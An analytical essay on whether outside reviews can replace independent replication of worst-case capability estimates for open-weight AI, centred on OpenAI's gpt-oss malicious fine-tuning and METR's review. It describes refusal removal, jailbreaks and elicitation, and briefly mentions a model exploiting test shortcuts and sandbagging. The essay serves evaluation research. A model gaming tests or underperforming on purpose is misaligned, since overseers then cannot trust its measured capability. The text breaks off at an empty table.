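# Can a Review of Methods Replace Independent Replication of Worst-Case AI Capability Estimates?

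## What a worst-case capability estimate is and how it can be checked

A worst-case capability estimate is an estimate of the most that a capable adversary with a stated budget could get an AI model to do in a dangerous domain, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers make these estimates before releasing a model, because ordinary tests mostly measure how the model behaves for ordinary users. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens, and its score is a poor guide to what someone could get from it after removing the refusals.

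The estimates matter most for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it in private and train it further, and the developer cannot withdraw it. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, OpenAI staff simulated an attacker by training the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in the model card, the document that accompanies a release, that even this version did not reach the level of danger the company calls High.

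Outsiders had no cheap way to test that claim. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to imitate an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing alone. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organizations besides the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such work, so the company asked outside groups to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiments. How much such a review can reveal, compared with a repetition, depends on what the experiment consists of and which parts of it a reader can see.

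### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or bars release. Developers set it in advance so that test results inform their decisions about development or deployment, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the novice could have managed with the tools of 2021. A High model needs strong safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Several of the safeguards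 on OpenAI's list, such as monitoring users or choosing who gets access, work only while the developer controls the model, so a finding of High probably comes close to ruling out an open-weight release.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework, so its wording may change. OpenAI was still using the thresholds that summer. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level (*Path to Astra*).

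With Astra, OpenAI could act on a failure to rule the capability out. To support its gpt-oss claim, the company had to rule the capability out, and do so for people who would never see the experiment. This is harder because a search that finds nothing may have been a weak search.

### Elicitation, fine-tuning, harnesses and rollouts

Elicitation means drawing a capability out of a model through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. If it is too weak, the test shows less than the model can do, which is called under-elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, testers are supposed to approximate everything the relevant adversary could extract. They use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, the best supporting software available and, if the company plans to release the weights, fine-tuning. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any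 one attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The same procedure can make a model better at hacking if it is rewarded for solving hacking exercises, or teach it to stop refusing harmful requests if it is rewarded for complying with them. Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) is fine-tuning that a developer carries out on its own model to imitate an attacker who removes the model's refusals and improves its dangerous skills.

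A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries during a test. It can determine whether a capability shows up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view. The budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) matters in the same way. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated-network tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tried.

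A rollout, or transcript, is the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Rollouts are usually the most detailed evidence outsiders see of what happened in a test.

### The experiment in five stages

A worst-case experiment runs through five stages, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. State the claim and the adversary. The developer writes down which capability would be dangerous and who is after it, with what skill, money and data. An adversary drawn too weak makes the model look safe.

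2. Train the model or otherwise elicit the capability. In the gpt-oss case this meant reinforcement learning on biology and hacking tasks. Poor data, a badly chosen setting or a plain bug will leave the model weaker than a real attacker's version.

3. Run the tests. The strengthened model attempts a set of tasks inside a harness. The tasks are stand-ins, since no developer is going to let a novice try to build a pathogen: finding the error in a laboratory protocol, say, or capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Tools can fail here, and time limits can cut attempts short.

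4. Score the attempts. A program, a person or another model marks each one. OpenAI recounts how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first found that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then noticed that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

5. Compare the scores with a threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, but the final finding rests on the judgment of an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, who weigh all the evidence. Somebody has to argue from marks on a protocol quiz to what a novice could do in a laboratory.

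Mistakes in the second stage are hard to detect in the later stages. If a bug halves what the model learns in training, the tests still run normally, the scoring is still correct, and the rollouts show serious attempts that fail. A model that really lacks the capability would produce much the same rollouts.

### Five kinds of check

In a methodology review, outsiders judge an experiment's design, evidence and reasoning without running it. They may read a draft paper, descriptions of the training data and a selection of rollouts, then question the developer's researchers. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss.

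A reanalysis is a new analysis of the data or records from the original experiment. Outsiders might rescore all the saved rollouts or recalculate the margins of error. Reviewers who have rollouts are doing a review if they only read them, and a reanalysis if they use them to produce their own result. Either way, they are limited to the attempts that the developer's model happened to make.

In same-method replication, outsiders rerun the experiment following the original procedure, which for a malicious fine-tuning experiment includes the training. In independent elicitation, outsiders study the same question but choose their own methods, such as different training data, another harness, or tests the developer didn't think of. In a partial reproduction, outsiders repeat some stages of the experiment or run a smaller version of it. They might rerun the tests on the model the developer has already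 trained, or apply the whole training recipe to a smaller model.

The Forum and the economist Michael Clemens have each drawn up a division of this territory, and neither lines up neatly with these five.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), dated August 4, the day before the gpt-oss release, separates confirmation from robustness. Confirmation takes the developer's own approach as given and asks whether the developer carried it out properly and whether the conclusions follow. It comes in three forms. Assessors doing replication testing run key evaluations again. In a methodology review they examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, whether they leave gaps, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. A holistic review follows the argument from the results to the decision to release. Robustness covers outsiders' own methods, including deliberate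 attacks on a model's safeguards. (The Forum has a third heading, supplementation, for outside experts who lend the developer a hand without checking a claim.)

In *The Meaning of Failed Replications*, Clemens (2015) tried to settle a dispute among economists over what it means when a study "fails to replicate". The working paper, published in final form in the *Journal of Economic Surveys* as Clemens (2017), found that "replication" was being used in incompatible senses. IZA, which issued the working paper, counts 41 definitions in it. Clemens's proposed test is whether the follow-up should, in expectation, give exactly the same number as the original. That is, both estimates must come from the same sampling distribution, the spread of results that would appear if researchers repeated a study endlessly with fresh samples.

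Two kinds of follow-up study pass the test. A verification applies the original analysis to the original data, or measures the same subjects again. A reproduction applies the original analysis to a new sample from the same population. Two other kinds fail the test, and Clemens classes them as robustness checks. A reanalysis changes the analysis, and an extension applies the original analysis to a different population or a much later time. If a study surveyed people in one city, surveying a new sample of its residents would be a reproduction, and surveying another city would be an extension.

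| Check | What stays the same | What changes | Frontier Model Forum | Clemens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | The whole experiment; nothing runs again | Who judges it | Methodology review, holistic review | No equivalent |
| Reanalysis | The rollouts and other records | Who analyzes them, and perhaps the scoring or statistics | No separate name | Verification if the analysis stays the same, reanalysis if it changes |
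| Same-method replication | Claim, starting model, procedure, scoring | Who runs it, and the chance variation of a new run | Replication testing | Reproduction |
| Independent elicitation | Claim, adversary, starting model | Training, harness or tests | Robustness assessment | Reanalysis, on a new sample |
| Partial reproduction | The procedure in the stages repeated | Scale or model, or which stages run | Replication testing, if only the tests run again | Reproduction on the same model, extension on another |

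The Frontier Model Forum describes "replication testing" as running evaluations again, with identical prompts and scoring, on a nearly identical model. It does not mention training the model again. So a developer could truthfully announce that outsiders had replicated its worst-case evaluation even if nobody had repeated the malicious fine-tuning that makes it a worst case. The Forum planned a further publication to map its terms onto established testing standards, but its *Publications* page, with entries up to July 31, 2026, does not list one.

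Clemens adds that if a replication gives a different answer, one of the two studies contains a fluke, a mistake or fraud, but if a robustness test gives a different answer, the original researchers may simply have made a choice that other competent people would dispute. Of 34 prominent critiques that Clemens sorted, mostly in economics, only 35% were replications in this sense. Similarly, a different score in a partial reproduction on a smaller model does not by itself show that the developer made an error.

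The analogy is imperfect, because an economist who estimates an effect with one set of control variables makes no claim about other sets, whereas a developer who makes a worst-case claim is in effect saying that no method within the adversary's means will push the model past the threshold. An outsider who pushes it past the threshold with a different method, on the stated budget, has therefore refuted the claim, even if the developer ran its own experiment without mistakes. Strict repetition can even fail to test the claim. FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide from an open-science group, gives the example of an old study of attitudes to celebrities, where a faithful copy would ask people about stars who may no longer mean anything to them. Repeating a 2025 attack step by step has a similar weakness once attackers have learned better ones.

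### What the Forum concedes about reading

The Frontier Model Forum is fairly positive about methodology reviews. Reviewers can notice that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill, or that a test is too easy or too hard to give useful warning. They help most when they review the design early enough for the developer to change it. Rerunning an experiment would not necessarily expose these faults, since a badly designed test can give the same misleading result every time. But the Forum writes that a methodology review "cannot catch implementation errors or runtime issues" that appear only when somebody runs the tests.

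This limit exists because a reviewer works mostly from the description of the method. Clemens insists that the "same" method in a replication is the method the original paper reports, whatever the original code really did. A replicator who follows the description and gets a different result may have discovered that the code and the description differ. Rollouts and logs reduce the limit somewhat because they can show a crashed tool or a refusal, so the Frontier Model Forum's "cannot" is a little too strong for a review that includes them. It holds best for the training stage, where a fault need not appear in any transcript. Holistic review has the same weakness, and the Forum acknowledges that documents show the intended design rather than the system in operation.

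The Forum expects replication testing to reveal implementation errors, biased scoring, and results that swing on small changes of wording. But replication is expensive, it may require secrets that the developer will not share, and two runs of the same model never match exactly. The Forum therefore suggests matching the check to the danger. Confirming selected results may be enough for a model far below a threshold, while a model close to one may also warrant tests using outsiders' own methods. This is sensible, but it is partly circular for a worst-case estimate, because the main evidence that a model is far below the threshold is the experiment the outsiders are supposed to check.

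## The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model up to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would give attackers much that they could not already get from other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues answered no to both questions, though they thought the model might add a little in biology. METR's review concerned only the first question.

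### The assumed attacker and the training

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, knowledge of machine learning, strong infrastructure for further training finished models, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget. This is a demanding assumption, at least for biology, where the High threshold concerns what a novice could do. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have, so in that respect the experiment should overstate the danger from novices.

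Someone with more money could still do more. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model left out that case, and METR was not asked about it.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should write down such assumptions before they test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description in the model card covers skill, infrastructure and money fairly well, but it omits how long the attacker has and how many people are helping, both of which matter for a project that depends on collecting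 data.

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals with an extra round of reinforcement learning, then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version on web browsing and specialist material, some of it from human experts. It trained the cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. OpenAI did all of this with the in-house software it uses to train its own reasoning models. It has not released the resulting versions.

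### Results in biology

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a reasoning model it had already placed below High. It also used baselines from human experts, which the table gives alongside the fine-tuned model's result.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix a faulty version of a published lab procedure (108 questions) | 54%, and a median of 42% | Below both |
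| TroubleshootingBench | The same kind of task, with 52 procedures that are not online | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that people rarely write down | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two |
| Multimodal virology | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |

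Whether the model "beats experts" therefore depends on the test and, for Tacit Knowledge, on which expert baseline is used. On that test, the model did better than a scientist at the 80th percentile but worse than the answers most of the scientists chose.

The case that gpt-oss-120b falls short of High in biology rests mainly on the two troubleshooting tests that use written-out procedures. METR anticipated this, noting that o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA was faulty, there was little other evidence that the model was below High, so several of METR's recommendations concerned that test.

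Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and allowing browsing. They also had many copies of the model answer the same question and vote, which did not help on the test where they tried it. An attacker might also restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. To test whether this would help, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data. The two did about equally well on biology questions, which suggests that restoring the data would not bring a quick gain. The test is indirect, though, because the models also differ in other ways.

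### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking skill. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the ordinary gpt-oss-120b was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five "cyber ranges", emulated networks in which a model must carry out all the steps of an attack. No model completed any of them unaided.

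An attacker might simply let the model try again and again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misreads a puzzle once is likely to misread it again. Wallace and colleagues therefore fitted the curve

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

in which an $\alpha$ below 1 makes extra attempts worth less. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They consider that feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline, for instance one searching published code for flaws, but a deterrent to anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. OpenAI's standard test has 16 attempts per challenge, so 367 is a long extrapolation.

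The researchers also found that attempts failed mostly because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on a promising approach too early. They attribute these failures to weak general ability, which more hacking practice would not fix. They may be right, but a better harness is also supposed to help with time management and tool use, and the researchers concede that their harnesses were basic.

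### What the researchers concede

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have under-elicited the model. Their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They did not build a harness that delegates work to several agents, though other groups had improved hacking performance with such harnesses. They also did no further training on the kind of raw text a model first learns from. Each of these gaps would make gpt-oss-120b look safer than it is.

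The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. The researchers did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, or give them the same tools, though OpenAI did use jailbreaks, prompts that get around refusals, to make them answer the long-form biology questions. These models would presumably have done better if an attacker had fully trained them, and gpt-oss-120b would then have added less to what was already available. The shortcut therefore does little to weaken the claim about added risk. It also does not support the claim that the model is below High, which has to hold without any comparison to other models. The researchers themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could eventually reach High without any single release looking like a large step.

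### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio (which also ran its own tests of the fine-tuned model) and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies AI agents that can hack. According to METR, OpenAI first gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. They then had an hour to question the paper's authors.

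The draft the reviewers read had preliminary results from o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiment afterwards, in light of their comments. This timing was good for improving the experiment, because advice that arrives after an expensive training run tends to be left for future work. But it also meant that the transcripts they had could not show whether the gpt-oss-120b run went well. METR later checked the gpt-oss-120b results only by reading the published paper.

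OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could usefully suggest. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. A deadline is reasonable for a company about to release a product, and without one the reviewers might have proposed impractical work. But the remedies for the weaknesses the researchers concede (a large new body of expert data, a sophisticated multi-agent harness and a new round of training on raw text) would probably each take longer than 14 business days. The rule therefore made it hard for reviewers to request the changes most likely to raise the estimate.

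### Counting the recommendations

By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them high urgency. It reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as incorporated, but METR's own table shows 8.

The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists the clarification of those criteria among the changes it made, while METR classes the request as only partially addressed and leaves it out of its total of 8. Including it gives 9.

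Other figures are harder to reconcile. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves 5 for SecureBio and Kang, but subtracting METR's 6 high-urgency recommendations from the 12 leaves 6, which is more than those two reviewers made in total. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or left some of METR's requests for information out of the 22. The company also reports acting on 11 recommendations, but the appendix to the model card lists 10. These discrepancies aren't sinister, but they prevent a reader from tracing each recommendation from the reviewer to its outcome.

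### What changed in the experiment

| Change that OpenAI lists | What it affected |
|---|---|
| More practice at finding errors in lab procedures | Training |
| Training settings checked with colleagues and changed where necessary | Training |
| Robustness checks on ProtocolQA, and a similar new test with unpublished procedures | Tests |
| An updated virology test, with a text-only version | Tests |
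| A harness that samples several possible next steps and picks the best, for cybersecurity | Harness |
| Plots of performance against the number of attempts | Analysis |
| Refusals separated from other failures | Analysis |
| Assumptions about low-resource attackers spelled out | Wording |
| Criteria for High clarified and ProtocolQA retained | Wording, plus a rerun of o3 |
| Makeup and calculation of the expert baselines stated | Wording |

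About half of the changes altered the experiment, and the rest altered how OpenAI analyzed or described it. The reporting changes also have some value. For example, if a developer does not separate refusals from failures, readers cannot tell whether a model lacks a skill or refused the task.

The new test, TroubleshootingBench, was probably the most useful addition. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, which may have been in a model's training data or which the model may find online. Experts wrote the TroubleshootingBench procedures from their own laboratory work and had to alter several steps of any they adapted from a publication. Since o3 and every version of gpt-oss-120b also scored below the experts on this test, the finding no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone.

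METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. METR does not explain the fault or say who noticed it. OpenAI mentions rerunning o3 with a list of blocked websites, so perhaps models had been finding the original procedures online. Correcting for that would be legitimate, but the change lowered scores on the test that mattered most in keeping the model below High, so both organizations should have explained it more fully.

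It is less clear that the review caused the change to the training data. METR had recommended biology data more like ProtocolQA, and it counts the new error-finding exercises as OpenAI's response. Wallace and colleagues write that they built those exercises because their initial experiments had shown that the model was weakest, relative to experts, at finding errors. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI describes the aim of testing such data as "to confirm no harmful uplift", which seems at odds with searching for the most harm a model can do.

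### What OpenAI declined

In the model card OpenAI explains three refusals, all of them of high-urgency recommendations.

- A reviewer wanted a "best-of-N" harness, which generates several answers and keeps the best, in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some places and expected little from doing it everywhere. The cybersecurity results support that expectation, since sampling of this kind never added more than four percentage points there. They are weaker evidence about biology.
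- A reviewer wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the threshold decision because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. The decision had consequences. Without ProtocolQA, the case for "below High" in biology would have leaned almost entirely on a brand-new benchmark with a baseline from 12 experts.
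- A reviewer wanted an estimate of what an attacker could do by combining models, with a stronger closed model handling the questions it is willing to answer and gpt-oss-120b filling in the rest. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its test questions anyway, because most are harmless stand-ins, so the calculation would show little.

This last reply is correct about the tests, but it doesn't resolve the reviewer's concern. A real attacker would run into refusals on the dangerous steps, which is where an unrestricted open model would be useful. If harmless stand-ins cannot measure that advantage, the experiment has a gap that further training of gpt-oss-120b would not close.

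OpenAI counted 11 recommendations that it did not act on. In its November 2025 post, it wrote that it had provided rationales for the items it did not adopt. The model card contains rationales for these three.

### The missing definition of High

METR asked what would qualify a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. METR asked again after the paper came out, and OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

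Preregistration means committing to a criterion before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards. It reassures outsiders only if they can check the commitment. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests developers could update the thresholds regularly if they show the new ones to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that relies on them.

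The gap affects everything else in the review. A reviewer can judge whether 108 questions about laboratory procedures are good, and whether the testing brought out the model's full ability to answer them. But checking the claim that the model stays below High requires comparing its capability with the High threshold, and METR had information about only one of the two.

### Contradictions on the page

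A careful reader with no access to the model can find several places where OpenAI's two documents disagree.

Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but OpenAI calls it the "consensus" baseline in both the model card and its current web version. The paper is more likely to be right. On multiple-choice questions, a consensus score is the score of whichever option most experts picked, but its meaning is unclear for the short written answers used here. The discrepancy does not change the result, because every model also scored below the 42% median. It remains, however, even though OpenAI listed expert baselines among the subjects clarified after the review.

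The documents also disagree about o3's ranking on Tacit Knowledge and about the cyber range results. According to the paper's text, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but according to the model card, o3 had the highest score. Zhang, citing the paper, puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind o3. The researchers write that all models scored zero on the cyber ranges unless they had hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints".

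These slips are small, and the reviewers could hardly have caught them in an early draft about o4-mini. Reading is a good way to find disagreements between two descriptions, but someone has to check the records to learn which description matches the experiment.

### Scrutiny after the release

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. The original abstract ended by saying that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the new abstract, Wallace and colleagues are more specific about their conclusion, writing that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Acceptance adds another round of specialist review, but conference referees judge the manuscript and do not retrain the model.

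The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered a different kind of outside judgment in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*. Greenblatt thought it perhaps 25% likely that, in retrospect, gpt-oss-120b would fit the description of High in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) area, and guessed 35% for o3. These are one person's rough numbers, and Greenblatt still expected the release to save lives on balance over the longer term. The o3 figure matters because much of OpenAI's argument is that gpt-oss-120b is weaker than o3 and o3 is below High. Someone who doubts that o3 is below High will not be much reassured that gpt-oss-120b is weaker, however well OpenAI ran the experiment.

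No outside group appears to have published an attempt to repeat the malicious fine-tuning, successful or not. Comparable experiments by other developers are also scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require such tests for every open-weight release. OpenAI deserves credit for running them, but because they are so rare, outsiders have nothing to compare its results with.

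### Was review "the right fit"?

In November 2025 OpenAI defended its decision to ask for a review. It argued that few outsiders have the infrastructure and expertise for worst-case experiments, so their own evaluations would probably not have led directly to insights about the worst case. OpenAI concluded that it was "more productive to focus external assessors on confirmation of the claims".

The claim that few groups have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment is partly right. The experiment relied on OpenAI's own training software and expert data, and the apparent lack of any outside repetition fits the claim. But the threat model assumes an attacker who also has strong training infrastructure and a large budget. If such attackers are realistic enough to plan for, some outside evaluator could presumably be equipped to the same level. More funding could close part of the gap between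 outside evaluators and OpenAI.

The inference that outside tests would have revealed little is weaker. A small team's failure would reveal little about what a rich attacker could do, but a success would refute the claim. Some of the work is also cheap. *Open Technical Problems* notes that attacks on a model's built-in safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Removing refusals was one of the two main sources of improvement in biology. The other, browsing, would have been harder to copy because the training used data from OpenAI's own research product. Outsiders could also go beyond reading about the experiment without paying to repeat all of it, by testing a model that OpenAI had trained, as SecureBio did.

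The review led to a second troubleshooting test, a search for better training settings, and clearer reporting. Getting these improvements this way probably took few resources. But OpenAI used the word "confirmation", and to confirm the claim, the reviewers would have needed evidence from the gpt-oss-120b run and a definition of High. They started with transcripts from another model and never received the definition. METR's published statement therefore contains recommendations and a tally of OpenAI's responses, but no verdict on whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b to High.

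## How much each kind of check should change a belief

If METR had given a verdict on gpt-oss-120b, its value would have depended on how likely a reviewer is to approve a correct worst-case estimate and how likely the same reviewer is to approve a wrong one. Nobody seems to have measured either probability for this kind of experiment, but algebra can still show how the two combine and which doubts each kind of check does not address.

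### Why a test result is a lower bound

Let $m$ be the model and $s$ an elicitation strategy, meaning a complete recipe of training data, settings, prompts, harness and number of attempts. Let $c(m,s)$ be the capability that the strategy brings out, and $S(B)$ the set of all strategies an attacker can afford on budget $B$, which covers skill and time as well as money. The worst case is

$$C^*(B)=\max_{s\in S(B)} c(m,s)$$

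A developer tries only some of these strategies, $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and its best score is

$$L=\max\{c(m,s_1),\dots,c(m,s_n)\}$$

The developer tries only some of the possible strategies, so its best score $L$ is a lower bound on the worst case, $L\le C^*(B)$. A safety claim needs an upper bound, because it requires $C^*(B)<T$, where $T$ is the capability threshold. This does not follow from $L<T$.

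For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. In cybersecurity they also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, once in the original wording and once after gpt-oss had reworded them. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could choose among many more strategies. OpenAI now advises evaluators to report a result as "only a lower-bound estimate" if scores are still rising after they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

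$L$ is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. A model that finds the answers online or exploits a shortcut in the scoring can get a score that overstates its capability.

If outsiders repeat $s_1,\dots,s_n$ exactly, they get $L$ again, give or take chance variation, and learn nothing about the strategies nobody tried. They can, however, discover errors in the original runs. If a bug in the original training meant that the developer ran only a damaged version of $s_1$, a correct rerun would score higher than the published result, perhaps above $T$.

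If outsiders try new strategies and find an affordable one that takes the model past the threshold, they refute the claim that it stays below. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, however many there are, but each makes it somewhat more believable, especially if the outsiders were skilled.

### Two routes to an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether a capability has been elicited optimally. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, whose success rate at exploiting one type of flaw in a benchmark rose from 5% to 71% on a single attempt after other researchers built it a better harness.

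They allow an exception for misuse, where evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it could do. In the notation above, if the developer has some strategy that works at least as well as every strategy in $S(B)$, then $L\ge C^*(B)$, and the developer's score is the upper bound it needs. This is presumably why OpenAI used its own training software on gpt-oss. But the argument requires the evaluators to be better than the attackers, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that publishing the weights puts attackers in essentially the same position as evaluators.

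The attackers also have more time, and $S(B)$ keeps growing after the release as people invent cheaper and better methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a technique discovered later can reveal that a model was released without sufficient safeguards.

The other option is to add a margin. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to OpenAI's remark that any one elicitation attempt gives only a lower bound on capability. The remark is true, but the tests are meant to give an upper bound, which a developer can estimate by adding a "safety buffer", a conservative guess at how much more capability better elicitation would reveal. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives similar advice. OpenAI writes in its framework that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments,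 but it provides for a conservative upper bound only where a model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

The buffer argument is right but incomplete, because no test result determines how big the buffer should be. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, it would have had to be at least 66 percentage points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats how much elicitation is enough as an open question, since there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. An upper bound on the worst case is therefore a judgment held with more or less confidence, and the sensible question about an outside check is how much it should change that confidence.

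### Bayes' rule for a passed check

Call an estimate right if the model really is below the threshold for the stated attacker, and wrong if it is not. Odds are the probability that the estimate is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. If $a$ is the chance that a right estimate passes a check, and $b$ the chance that a wrong one passes, then Bayes' rule gives

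$$\text{odds after a pass}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The fraction $a/b$ is the likelihood ratio. A check that approves everything has $a=b=1$, so it should not change a belief, however eminent the reviewers are. The ratio depends mostly on $b$, because $a$ can never be more than 1, while a small $b$ can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

Psychologists have a related ratio for repeated experiments, the replication Bayes factor, which Verhagen and Wagenmakers introduced in 2014. It compares how well the new data fit an effect like the original study's with how well they fit no effect. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) extends it to more complicated designs. *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (2024) contrasts it with more traditional default tests, whose alternative hypothesis takes little from the original study. The factor would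 be somewhat useful for comparing two runs of the same worst-case experiment, but it would not help assess strategies that both runs left out.

### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow. Before any outside check, the odds that the estimate is right are 4 to 1, or 80%. That is not especially pessimistic, because if each of the experiment's five stages had an independent 95% chance of being sound, all five would be sound only 77% of the time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers part of an argument about cyber misuse that also needs several independent claims to hold, and suggests that high confidence will be very hard to reach.

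Suppose 40% of wrong estimates come from a design flaw that a reader could see, such as a test that misses the dangerous skill. Another 30% come from a hidden execution fault, such as a training bug. In the remaining 30%, the developer did everything properly but never tried a strategy that would have worked. Suppose also that each check wrongly fails a right estimate 10% of the time, so $a=0.9$ throughout. This could happen because reviewers object to a flaw that made no difference, or because outside testers count a success that came from a leaked answer.

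| | Methodology review | Same-method replication | Independent elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
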